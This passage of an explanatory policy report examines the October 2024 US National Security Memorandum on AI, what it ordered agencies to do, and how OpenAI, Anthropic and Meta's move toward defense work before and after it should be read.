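# The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and the frontier developers' turn to defense work

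## What is the claim about the memorandum and the AI companies?

On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. In it, he ordered the defense and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly and to put safeguards around its use. Within six weeks, three of the American companies that build the most capable AI models had announced work for US national security.

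On November 4, Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that the company was opening its Llama language models to US agencies working on defense and to their contractors. On November 7, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a partnership with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large firms, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. In a joint release carried by Business Wire, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, they promised defense and intelligence agencies access to Claude. On December 4, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partnered with Anduril, a defense technology company, to improve the systems that protect troops from drones. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI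 for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called Anduril a weapons maker and the deal OpenAI's biggest step yet into defense.

The three announcements came eleven, fourteen and forty-one days after the signing, so it is easy to infer that the memorandum caused them. The claim is that the government's treatment of AI as a national security matter, which NSM-25 put into a presidential order, led the developers to take up defense work. In the strong version, the companies would otherwise have stayed out. In a weaker version, they would have taken it up anyway, but the memorandum made them do so sooner or on different terms.

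The Loop's *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* makes a broader version of the claim. It argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic used to present themselves as neutral builders working for all of humanity. It says this neutrality depended on keeping their work separate from security thinking, and that the separation is weakening as the companies become part of the state apparatus without being nationalized.

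What caused the companies to turn to defense work affects what other countries conclude about them and what a later president could undo. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that China may come to see American AI labs as parts of a national security project. A later president might be able to reverse the turn with a new order if the memorandum caused it, but withdrawing the memorandum would change little if the cause was rivalry with China or the prospect of revenue.

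Political scientists call the first half of this story securitization, in which someone presents an issue as a security threat and an audience accepts exceptional measures to deal with it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the idea to the United States, using twenty-five speech acts (public statements that have political effects). NSM-25 plainly fits the first part of this definition. Biden warned that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors." A senior official told reporters that failing to adopt the technology could expose the country to a "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China," according to *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024).

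It is less clear whether anything exceptional followed. Renting software through a cloud company is an ordinary purchase for a government agency, but when a company sets aside its own rule against military use, that is closer to exceptional in the theory's sense.

Observers also disagree about how far securitization has gone. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, notes that President Trump talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits when he presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI. He could have sold it as a military win over China. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, treats the government's later attempts to control access to the newest models as the clearest signs yet of securitization. Both may be right, since they are looking at different events.

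### What a national security memorandum is

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the executive branch. Each administration renames these orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains: George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump issues National Security Presidential Memoranda. Many stay classified for years. Galvin's *Overlooked Orders* (2024), a study of such directives since the Carter administration, describes them as notices to department and agency heads, usually requiring them to act.

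The name makes no legal difference. In January 2000 the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) advised the White House that a directive has the same force as an executive order and stays in effect under a new president unless its text says otherwise. NSM-25 could therefore outlast Biden's term. It remained in force until June 5, 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced it in one sentence.

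A national security memorandum binds agencies, not companies. Biden addressed NSM-25 to twenty-six people, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, all of them government officials. The memorandum provided no money. Biden made its execution "subject to the availability of appropriations," so agencies could spend only what Congress had given them. Another clause denied outsiders any right they could enforce in court, so no company could use the memorandum to sue for a contract. Both clauses are standard (Trump kept them in NSPM-11), so they aren't evidence of how much Biden wanted the companies' help.

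A week after the signing, the law firm DLA Piper wrote in *White House issues "first-ever" National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) that the document was not enforceable through law. That describes a company's practical position, but it would mislead an agency head, who would be disobeying the president by ignoring the memorandum.

Directives of this kind can still reach industry through the agencies. Galvin cites one from May 1986, which President Reagan used to have the Departments of Defense and Commerce give American machine-tool makers incentives to improve their production base. Galvin also cites a national security memorandum on protecting the American advantage in AI, which Trump signed on February 11, 2019, and which the government has not released. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to carry out an action plan under that memorandum. Presidents were therefore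 treating AI as a national security matter more than five years before NSM-25. If that treatment moved the companies, it could have done so earlier.

NSM-25 also has a classified annex, which Biden described as covering additional sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The public text is therefore strong evidence of what Biden openly asked of agencies, but weaker evidence of everything the government may have wanted.

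### The working vocabulary

Biden defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. Companies that build such models, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

Developers set usage policies for their models, which are rules on what customers may do with them and can be stricter than the law. A developer that forbids military use has to change its policy or make an exception before it can supply an army. Gizmodo described Meta's November announcement as a shift away from the company's acceptable use policy.

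NSM-25 dealt especially with AI in national security systems, which have their own security rules. The legal definition, which NIST reprints in its glossary under *national security system*, covers information systems that agencies or their contractors use for intelligence, for the command of forces, inside weapons, or for other work critical to military and intelligence missions. It also covers systems that hold classified information. Routine payroll or personnel software does not qualify just because a military agency runs it.

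Getting a commercial model onto classified networks requires accreditation. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Impact Level 2 covers information cleared for public release, and Level 4 covers controlled but unclassified material. Level 5 adds national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. The agency authorizes a particular cloud service, not the company behind it, so an AI developer can use a service that another company has had accredited. Anthropic could reach secret-level users by placing Claude inside an environment that Palantir had already had accredited at Level 6.

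### Five routes of influence, and one rival

The memorandum neither commands companies nor pays them, so it could influence them only indirectly. It could plausibly do this in five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

The simplest way the memorandum could have drawn developers into defense work is by raising demand. Agencies ordered to adopt AI ask for more of it, and developers respond by supplying it. If this happened, there should be new programs, requests for bids and budget lines that officials tie to NSM-25, with contracts following months later because federal budgeting takes that long. A deal within days of the memorandum would fit this explanation poorly, unless the agency had already been asking for it.

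Easier purchasing would take even longer to have an effect. Officials would have to simplify the contracting rules until a company with no experience of government work could compete. Biden allowed 210 days just for recommendations on the rules, so results were unlikely to appear before the middle of 2025. The sign of an effect would be developers selling directly to the Pentagon. The old obstacles were still in place in November 2024. Axios noted in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that companies already experienced in public-sector contracting had a head start, which is a good reason for a young AI company to partner with Palantir.

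A developer might also want the business but hesitate over what the agencies would do with its models. In the permission route, the government's published limits on its own conduct make the work acceptable to executives and staff. If this happened, companies would cite those limits when explaining their decisions, and they would loosen their usage policies only after October 24. They should also become uneasy if a later president removed the limits. Permission is the only route that events in 2026 could test in this second way.

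The memorandum could also have influenced companies as a signal. A president's order can show them that the government expects their help, even before any agency contacts them. DLA Piper recommended reading NSM-25 as an indicator of White House thinking, though the firm had future regulation in mind more than contracts. A signal can reach companies quickly, so gaps of eleven or fourteen days don't count against this explanation. Strong evidence for it would be a company with no defense plans that changed course after the memorandum, or an executive who named the memorandum as a reason.

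Developers might have started preparing for the memorandum before it was signed. Biden had called for it in an executive order of October 2023, as Miller and Lennett recount, so any company that followed AI policy had about a year's notice. If developers did prepare, one would find revised usage policies, new hires and talks with contractors during that year, along with some record connecting them to the expected memorandum. Without such a record, no deal's date could count against the claim, because a deal after the signing would be treated as a response and a deal before it as anticipation.

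The rival explanation is that the memorandum and the deals had the same causes. The most obvious possible cause is competition with China, which comes up throughout Biden's text and Clegg's post. The OpenAI and Anduril release, which ASDNews republished as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), refers to an "accelerating race between the United States and China." Axios's *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) also places the deal in the context of that competition. Advances in the technology may be another cause. Biden acknowledged that the recent leap in AI had happened mostly outside government and that much of the expertise was in private companies. Once those companies had models that could sort intelligence reports or summarize maintenance records, agencies had a reason to buy and developers had a reason to sell, with or without a presidential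 order. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI had been seeking more national security work with the government for months. The presidential election on November 5, the day after Meta's announcement, gave every company another reason to think about its standing in Washington.

If shared causes explain most of what happened, the companies should have begun preparing before they could have known much about the memorandum. They should also seek work from allied governments, which an American president doesn't direct, and their defense work should continue after the memorandum is gone. Demand, purchasing and permission can in principle be distinguished from shared causes, because each depends on something specific that agencies did or that Biden promised. The signal is much harder to distinguish, because a company responding to Biden's message about China would probably make the same announcements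 at the same time as one responding to China itself.

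## What did the memorandum order, and what did it offer companies?

For much of the twentieth century, the US government paid for the technologies that changed warfare. Biden opened NSM-25 by recalling several of them, including radar, nuclear propulsion and the Global Positioning System. By contrast, private companies held much of the computing power and expertise behind the latest advances in AI.

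On December 9, 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded (transcript, CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). He said that when the department paid the inventors, officials understood their work and could shape it, but that they now had very little control over what companies released. He said the memorandum laid out how the government would bring in these AI systems.

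Biden expected AI to keep improving because he saw little sign of weakening in the forces behind recent progress: better algorithms, more efficient chips, heavier investment and larger training datasets. He said the government therefore had to act with "responsible speed," in partnership with industry, civil society and academia, or the country would risk losing ground. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argued in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of line-by-line comments on the text, that the American lead is of little use if the best American labs are roughly 18 to 24 months ahead of their Chinese competitors but the Pentagon is five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI.

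### AI leadership as a security matter

Biden set three objectives. The United States must lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the government must use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and it must keep working toward a stable international framework for governing AI.

The first objective made the AI industry's success a national security matter. Biden said that leadership in responsible AI development benefits national security by making military and intelligence applications possible, producing economic growth, and preventing strategic surprise. He also warned that giving up the lead would damage American foreign policy and erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide.

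To help sustain the US lead in AI, Biden declared it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreign AI workers enter the country, and told three departments to use all available legal authorities to attract them. He also warned that competitors might soon put resources into research that American developers could not match without supportive government policies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, collected its experts' reactions in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, Emelia Probasco, concluded that the government now saw AI companies as a strategic asset to protect.

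Biden mainly had China in mind as the competitor. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that he never named it in the public text. The officials who presented the memorandum did name it.

CSIS also observed that Biden concentrated on frontier models and mostly passed over the specialized AI of the previous decade, such as face recognition. That put companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at the center of the policy. But Sam Bresnick of CSET wrote that the potential uses of frontier models in military decision-making and logistics were still largely unproven, and that the memorandum did not cover smaller models for drones and other hardware. The public text therefore made no specific request for work like OpenAI's anti-drone project with Anduril.

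### What Biden told agencies to do for companies

Purchasing was the subject closest to the companies' interests. Biden gave the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group then had to send recommendations to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the government's common purchasing rules.

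Biden specified that the recommendations should help agencies buy AI faster while keeping checks on safety, and should let companies without experienced contracting teams "meaningfully compete." Officials were to prioritize a vendor's technical capability when comparing offers, which would help a company with an excellent model but no history of defense contracts. Agencies were also to share AI systems where they could, so that one sale might reach several customers.

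None of this changed any rules, and the council only had to "consider proposing amendments" after receiving the recommendations. CSIS credited the White House with picking the right problems, but noted that these barriers were long known and that agencies had struggled to remove them before.

Faster accreditation may have been the more practical offer, because a model can't run on a classified network without accreditation. Biden told every agency that uses AI on national security systems to take all appropriate steps to speed up the approval of AI systems and the accreditation of the larger systems that contain them. He set no deadline or target, so it would be hard to show that an agency had failed to comply, or that a particular approval came sooner because of the order.

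Biden also asked defense and intelligence officials to stay in regular contact with AI companies, defense companies and investors to learn about new capabilities early. An official could have acted on this right away by calling a developer, which would leave little public record. This is one reason the absence of a formal program in late 2024 doesn't prove that the memorandum had no effect.

Other provisions offered companies help whether or not they sold anything to the military:

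- **Protection from espionage.** Biden gave officials 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help it identify foreign threats to the AI industry. He also told the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to secrets such as training techniques. He was especially concerned about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can avoid most of the cost of building it.
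- **Computing infrastructure.** The White House chief of staff's office was to coordinate faster permits, approvals and incentives for data centers, power generation and transmission lines. Biden told several departments to use their existing powers to invest in strategic AI technologies and to encourage private investment.
- **Foreign talent.** Officials had 90 days to meet and explore ways of speeding up visa processing for applicants who work with sensitive technologies.

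The infrastructure effort started before the memorandum was signed. Buchanan told CSIS that senior White House officials had met the chief executives of AI companies, along with chip, data-center and utility companies, in September 2024 to discuss what was holding up construction. They met before the signing because they knew the memorandum was coming. The meeting shows that AI executives were already dealing with senior White House officials, but Buchanan did not mention defense contracts when he described it.

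### Voluntary testing

Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the government's main point of contact for developers who want their models tested. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other models with such abilities.

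Other agencies would run classified tests. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop a way to test how useful models are in cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same time to seek a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks, and then had to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model.

All of this depended on developers agreeing to take part. Biden made the institute's tests "subject to private sector cooperation." If the institute found a serious danger, it was to tell the developer and recommend what to do about it, but Biden gave it no power to stop a release.

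The agency that wanted a model, not the institute, judged whether it was fit for military use, as Miller and Lennett noted. A developer could therefore submit its models for safety testing and never sell to the Pentagon, or do the reverse. Still, the testing program gave developers a reason to deal with security agencies, and some developers already had agreements with the institute to test models before release.

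Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due in the next year that were wholly or partly the institute's responsibility, and warned that the institute lacked significant funding and staff.

### The limits the government set for itself

Biden put the detailed rules for using AI in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), or AI Framework. It applies to AI that is part of a national security system, including commercial models that agencies buy. Separate rules from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, cover other government uses.

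The AI Framework tells agencies to obey domestic and international law, and then lists nine prohibited uses. Agencies may not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of protected rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion;
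- infer a person's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as supporting the health of government staff who consent;
- infer traits such as religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff who are responsible for the estimates;
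- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum and entry to the country;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Most of these prohibitions are narrow. Two cover only conduct that was already unlawful, and several others apply only when an agency relies "solely" on one kind of information or skips a safeguard. The nuclear rule comes closest to a flat ban, but Breaking Defense (2024) described it as a restatement of long-standing US policy. Agencies may still use AI to help determine a person's immigration status, as long as the AI doesn't make the final decision.

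That kind of assistance falls into a second category, called high-impact use. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy, safety or similar interests. The White House presumed this of several activities, including:

- tracking or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action;
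- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other security threat, where this could affect their liberty, job or immigration status;
- working with sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into weapons;
- deploying malicious software that could spread by itself or rewrite its own code without human oversight;
- using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis.

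Agencies had 180 days to start following minimum practices before any high-impact use of AI. They had to write down the AI's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and could not use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. They also had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against excessive trust in its output, and keep monitoring it. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it for its intended purpose.

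One of the practices requires an agency that can't see a model's training data to get enough descriptive information about the data from the supplier, and to document in general terms where the data came from. The duty falls on the agency, but a company that wanted the sale would have to provide that information.

Each agency's chief AI officer could also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, for up to a year at a time, if following them would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or if one of a few other conditions applied. The officer had to give written reasons and report the waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Agencies could not waive the nine prohibitions (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*).

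The AI Framework reassured developers considering defense work on only some subjects. It had written rules against letting AI decide asylum cases or weaken human control over nuclear weapons. It added nothing new on autonomous weapons, which the White House left to an existing Defense Department policy, Directive 3000.09. Its list of prohibited uses also contained no general ban on using AI for surveillance or for choosing targets.

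The reassurance was also easy to withdraw. The National Security Council's deputies committee, a group of senior officials below cabinet rank, could change the AI Framework, including by loosening its rules, without a new presidential memorandum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House official, praised this arrangement in Just Security's collection of expert reactions because it would let the rules keep up with the technology.

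### What Biden left out

NSM-25 contains no contract and names no AI company as a supplier. Biden set aside no money for buying models, and Sullivan, his national security adviser, said on the day of the memorandum's release that the administration wanted to work with Congress to fund its requirements. The public text doesn't require developers to sell to the government, submit their models for testing or report on their work.

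Biden also didn't ask developers to change their usage policies. A company that already prohibited military use could keep its prohibition without violating anything in the public text.

On a press call the day before the release, a reporter asked whether the administration would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding. A senior official replied that the memorandum was mainly about the government "making commitments ourselves." The White House published the transcript as *Background Press Call* (2024).

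The classified annex could contain an order to recruit AI companies, but an official on the call said that it mainly addressed threats from adversaries, which makes such an order less likely. The annex does give agencies tasks, since Biden required them to report on what they had done under it as well as under the public text. Without access to the annex, nobody outside the government can check whether any of those tasks involved developers.

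### How officials presented the memorandum

Jake Sullivan introduced NSM-25 on October 24 at the National Defense University in Washington, which trains senior military officers and civilian officials. He was speaking to the people who would have to carry out the memorandum, and he mostly urged them to move quickly. He said America could have the best team "but lose because we didn't put it on the field," so it had to deploy AI in its security agencies faster than its rivals did in theirs (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, White House, 2024).

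Sullivan was more direct than Biden about where the AI would come from. He said agencies would have to work more closely with "non-traditional vendors, such as leading AI companies and cloud computing providers," which in practice meant using the most advanced systems just after companies had developed them. He also said that major technology companies, because they were American, had given the country a real lead in national security, and that the government wanted to extend it.

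Sullivan defended the safeguards as a way to adopt AI faster, comparing them to early railroad safety standards, which let trains run at higher speeds. Officials tend to avoid a system when they aren't sure whether it is safe or whether they may use it. An official on the press call made a similar argument about the prohibited uses, saying that agencies experiment less when law and policy are unclear. CSIS found this plausible for a large bureaucracy, where employees avoid new tools for fear of breaking rules they don't know about. Neither Sullivan nor the officials on the call presented the safeguards as a way to win over hesitant companies.

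The officials sometimes described stronger orders than the public text contains. Sullivan said the memorandum made threats to the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority, but the text orders only that priorities be reviewed and recommendations made. An official on the call said the White House was directing agencies to "gain access to the most powerful AI systems and put them to use." Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) then reported that agencies had been told to procure such systems. Biden wrote that the government must harness powerful AI, but the specific tasks he assigned were mostly to study, recommend, coordinate and speed up.

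This matters for the memorandum's effect as a signal to companies, because executives were at least as likely to hear the speech or read the news as to study nearly 40 pages of instructions to agencies. CSIS listed American AI companies among the four audiences the White House probably had in mind, and thought the memorandum set out what the government wanted from them and for them. According to CSIS, the National Security Council official Maher Bitar said in June 2024 that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once."

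### How outsiders judged the balance

In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, civil-liberties groups asked the White House to disclose which AI systems the coming memorandum would cover, how agencies were using them and what safeguards applied. They also asked for regular, substantive reports to Congress.

They got little of this. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, wrote in the Just Security collection that agencies had to report to the president or the national security adviser but not to Congress. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center pointed out that the public would not know which programs fell under the new rules and which fell under the budget office's. The AI Framework does require agencies to publish the number of their waivers every year, and their privacy and civil-liberties officers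 must describe each waiver in their own annual reports. Patel thought these descriptions could be important but was waiting to see how much they would reveal, because similar mechanisms had often produced sanitized reports.

Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the requirements to track risks and test for bias, but objected that agencies would go on "policing themselves." Both Toomey and Patel objected to the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people based "solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights. They argued that an agency can get around the ban by citing another reason, however weak. Toomey also found no general right for people to learn that an AI system had harmed them or to seek a remedy.

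Given these criticisms, the AI Framework could have offered a cautious developer only limited reassurance. A company that relied on it would be trusting agencies to interpret narrow rules, grant their own waivers and report mostly to other officials. A developer that wanted firmer guarantees would have to put them in its own contracts or usage policy.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the rules could unduly restrict useful work. He wrote that China would not respect American limits, so the government should keep reviewing the prohibited and high-impact categories. Bill Drexel of CNAS welcomed the support for American computing power and the protection of companies from espionage, but thought Biden had put too much weight on frontier models, since many of the most transformative military uses of AI so far had little to do with them.

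Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press, counted sixteen uses of the phrase "democratic values" in the memorandum and warned readers not to let the language distract them from its purpose. He thought Biden was preparing the bureaucracy to build AI into every aspect of military, intelligence and law enforcement work. Hendrix also read the text as an admission that the government had come to depend on a handful of companies, and that it could coordinate them and buy from them but did not control the technology.

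Several reviewers doubted that much would happen without the next president's support. The American Institute of Physics reported that most of the deadlines fell after Biden left office, and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS warned that agencies often resist reform unless leaders at the top of government keep pushing for years.

Probasco wrote that American technology companies were more engaged in national security than ever, partly because many had helped Ukraine after Russia's invasion. By October 2024 they were already strengthening their ties with the US military and pressing the Defense Department to change the policies that slowed its purchases.

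## What defense work had the companies taken on before the memorandum?

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with a Defense Department agency more than fourteen months before Biden signed NSM-25. On August 9, 2023, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build AI systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. DARPA (2023) announced that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would make their technology and expertise available to contestants.

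This was mild work by military standards, since the contestants were to protect the software behind power grids, factories and much of the internet. The companies could hardly have joined in August 2023 to prepare for a national security memorandum, because Biden did not call for one until that October. The government had still sought them out in other ways. The White House promoted the competition in *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge* (2023), which named all four companies.

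### OpenAI drops its military ban

OpenAI's rules seemed to forbid this kind of project. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm," and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The company then rewrote the policy and removed "military and warfare" without announcing the change. The Intercept revealed it in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI still told users not to harm themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example of harm.

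OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix added that it wanted to pursue some national security uses, such as the cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it had not been clear whether its old policy allowed such work. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had dropped its ban on weapons development, but the company's statement to the newspaper contradicted this.

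Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, confirmed the DARPA work in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) and described early talks with the government about preventing veteran suicide. PYMNTS quoted her as calling the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military," which had led many people to think it ruled out projects they approved of.

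The dates support this account, in which OpenAI took on the work first and changed its rule to fit five months later. But if OpenAI had only wanted to help DARPA, it could have written an exception for cybersecurity, and it instead removed the whole category. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* cited The Information's view that the new policy would probably let OpenAI supply software to help defense analysts interpret data or write code.

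Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has long studied AI, told The Intercept that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the company had replaced a clear prohibition with an emphasis on flexibility and obeying the law.

It is unclear how much the old ban restrained anyone. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it planned to enforce the ban. The Intercept also reviewed custom versions of ChatGPT and found signs that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork.

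### OpenAI looks for government customers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed military AI at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in May 2024. According to the transcript, *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (Brookings, 2024), he said OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies," but that he also wanted people in countries whose governments he disagreed with to benefit from the technology.

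Michael O'Hanlon, one of the moderators, asked about a swarm of defensive drones that would shoot down North Korean rockets and artillery shells faster than a human could decide to fire. Altman replied that he had never heard anyone object to using AI against incoming missiles when there was so little time to act. He was less sure about shooting down aircraft with pilots aboard, hoped OpenAI would never have to make that decision, and said he would call defense experts if it did. Altman announced no military business that day, but he was already comfortable with AI in some air defenses seven months before the Anduril partnership.

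OpenAI was also recruiting former national security officials. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined its board in June 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025). Katrina Mulligan, who had worked for the Army, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and President Obama's National Security Council, joined the company in 2024 and was running its federal partnerships by June 2025. The newspaper didn't give the month she joined, so she may have arrived after the memorandum.

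In October, about a week before the signing, Dane Stuckey announced that he was leaving Palantir to become OpenAI's chief information security officer. Lazzaro (2024) acknowledged in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that this could be an ordinary hire. A company worried about spies stealing its models has good reason to recruit security specialists, whether or not it wants military customers. These appointments are therefore weaker evidence of a turn to defense than the policy change is.

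The military could also get OpenAI's technology without a contract between OpenAI and the Pentagon. Microsoft, a major defense contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2024 and resold OpenAI's software. Lazzaro reported that in August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir joined with US defense and intelligence agencies to offer AI and data-analysis services in classified environments, centered on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A leading frontier model therefore had a route into classified work about two months before NSM-25. Anthropic announced a very similar arrangement in November, also with Palantir but with a different cloud company.

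*The new 'land grab' for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reported in November 2024 that Microsoft had recently won approval for defense agencies to use OpenAI's models through its cloud for information at lower levels of security clearance. Microsoft had needed years of investment in specialized infrastructure to win that approval, so most of the preparation must have come before October 24, even if the approval itself came later.

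OpenAI was also seeking defense work more directly. Lazzaro, citing Forbes, reported that it had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps technology companies sell to the government, in the hope of winning Defense Department work. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI partners with government contractors to enter the defense contracting market*, a brief summary of the Forbes report, reports that OpenAI's products were added to CHESS, a government purchasing tool that lets agencies buy quickly and with little paperwork. OpenAI had not yet won a Defense Department contract that way.

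On October 17, a week before Biden signed NSM-25, Lazzaro concluded that OpenAI was seeking military uses it had banned a year earlier. Lazzaro inferred this mainly from the policy change, the Carahsoft deal and the work already under way, and described no particular sales meeting. The inference looks sound, since Bloomberg Law later reported that OpenAI had been seeking national security work for months.

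### Anthropic makes exceptions for intelligence agencies

In June 2024, Anthropic announced that its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models were available in the AWS marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, an AWS service for government customers. Anthropic had kept its general usage policy but drafted contract terms that let "carefully selected government agencies" do things the policy would otherwise forbid.

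The exceptions allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic gave three examples: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Its other restrictions still applied to these agencies, including those on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

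The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the dangers a model poses. Anthropic would have had to make a new decision before offering the same terms for a higher-level model.

Anthropic wrote these limits four months before the White House published the AI Framework. The company referred to agencies' legal authorities and the good it expected Claude to do, but not to any coming presidential rules on how agencies could use AI. It had therefore set its own terms for intelligence work before Biden offered any. Those terms were still narrow, so the AI Framework could in principle have led it to go further.

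In 2023, Anthropic "began building the infrastructure, partnerships, regulatory approvals, and capabilities" for US government work, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). It filed the complaint in March 2026, when it sued the Department of War and other agencies in a dispute over its usage restrictions. The complaint mentions partnerships with cloud companies and a long effort to win authorization under FedRAMP, the government's program for approving the security of cloud products.

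The complaint is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic had reason to make its cooperation look long and deep, since it was arguing that the government had turned on a trusted partner because of the company's opinions. It gave no month for the start in 2023 and no dates for the cloud partnerships or the authorization. FedRAMP approval also helps companies sell to civilian agencies, so seeking it doesn't prove Anthropic had defense customers in mind.

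A start in 2023 is believable, because DARPA's announcement independently links Anthropic to a Defense Department agency that August, and the company's models were in the intelligence marketplace by June 2024. It is harder to tell how much of the early work was for defense.

Anthropic also stated in the complaint that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Energy Department on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. It did not give the month. If the evaluation took place before October 24, when Biden gave the same department classified testing tasks in NSM-25, officials were already doing something close to what he then ordered. A later evaluation could have been an early result of the memorandum. Anthropic cited the evaluation as evidence that the government trusted it with secrets, and did not describe what it measured.

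The complaint is also imprecise about Anthropic's deals with defense contractors. The company said these partnerships had existed "since 2024," but the only one it cited was the Palantir deal of November 7, after the memorandum. Its first direct agreement with the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, came in 2025. Before the memorandum, Anthropic had suitable contract terms and a place in the intelligence agencies' marketplace, but it had not publicly named a military customer.

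### Meta keeps its military ban

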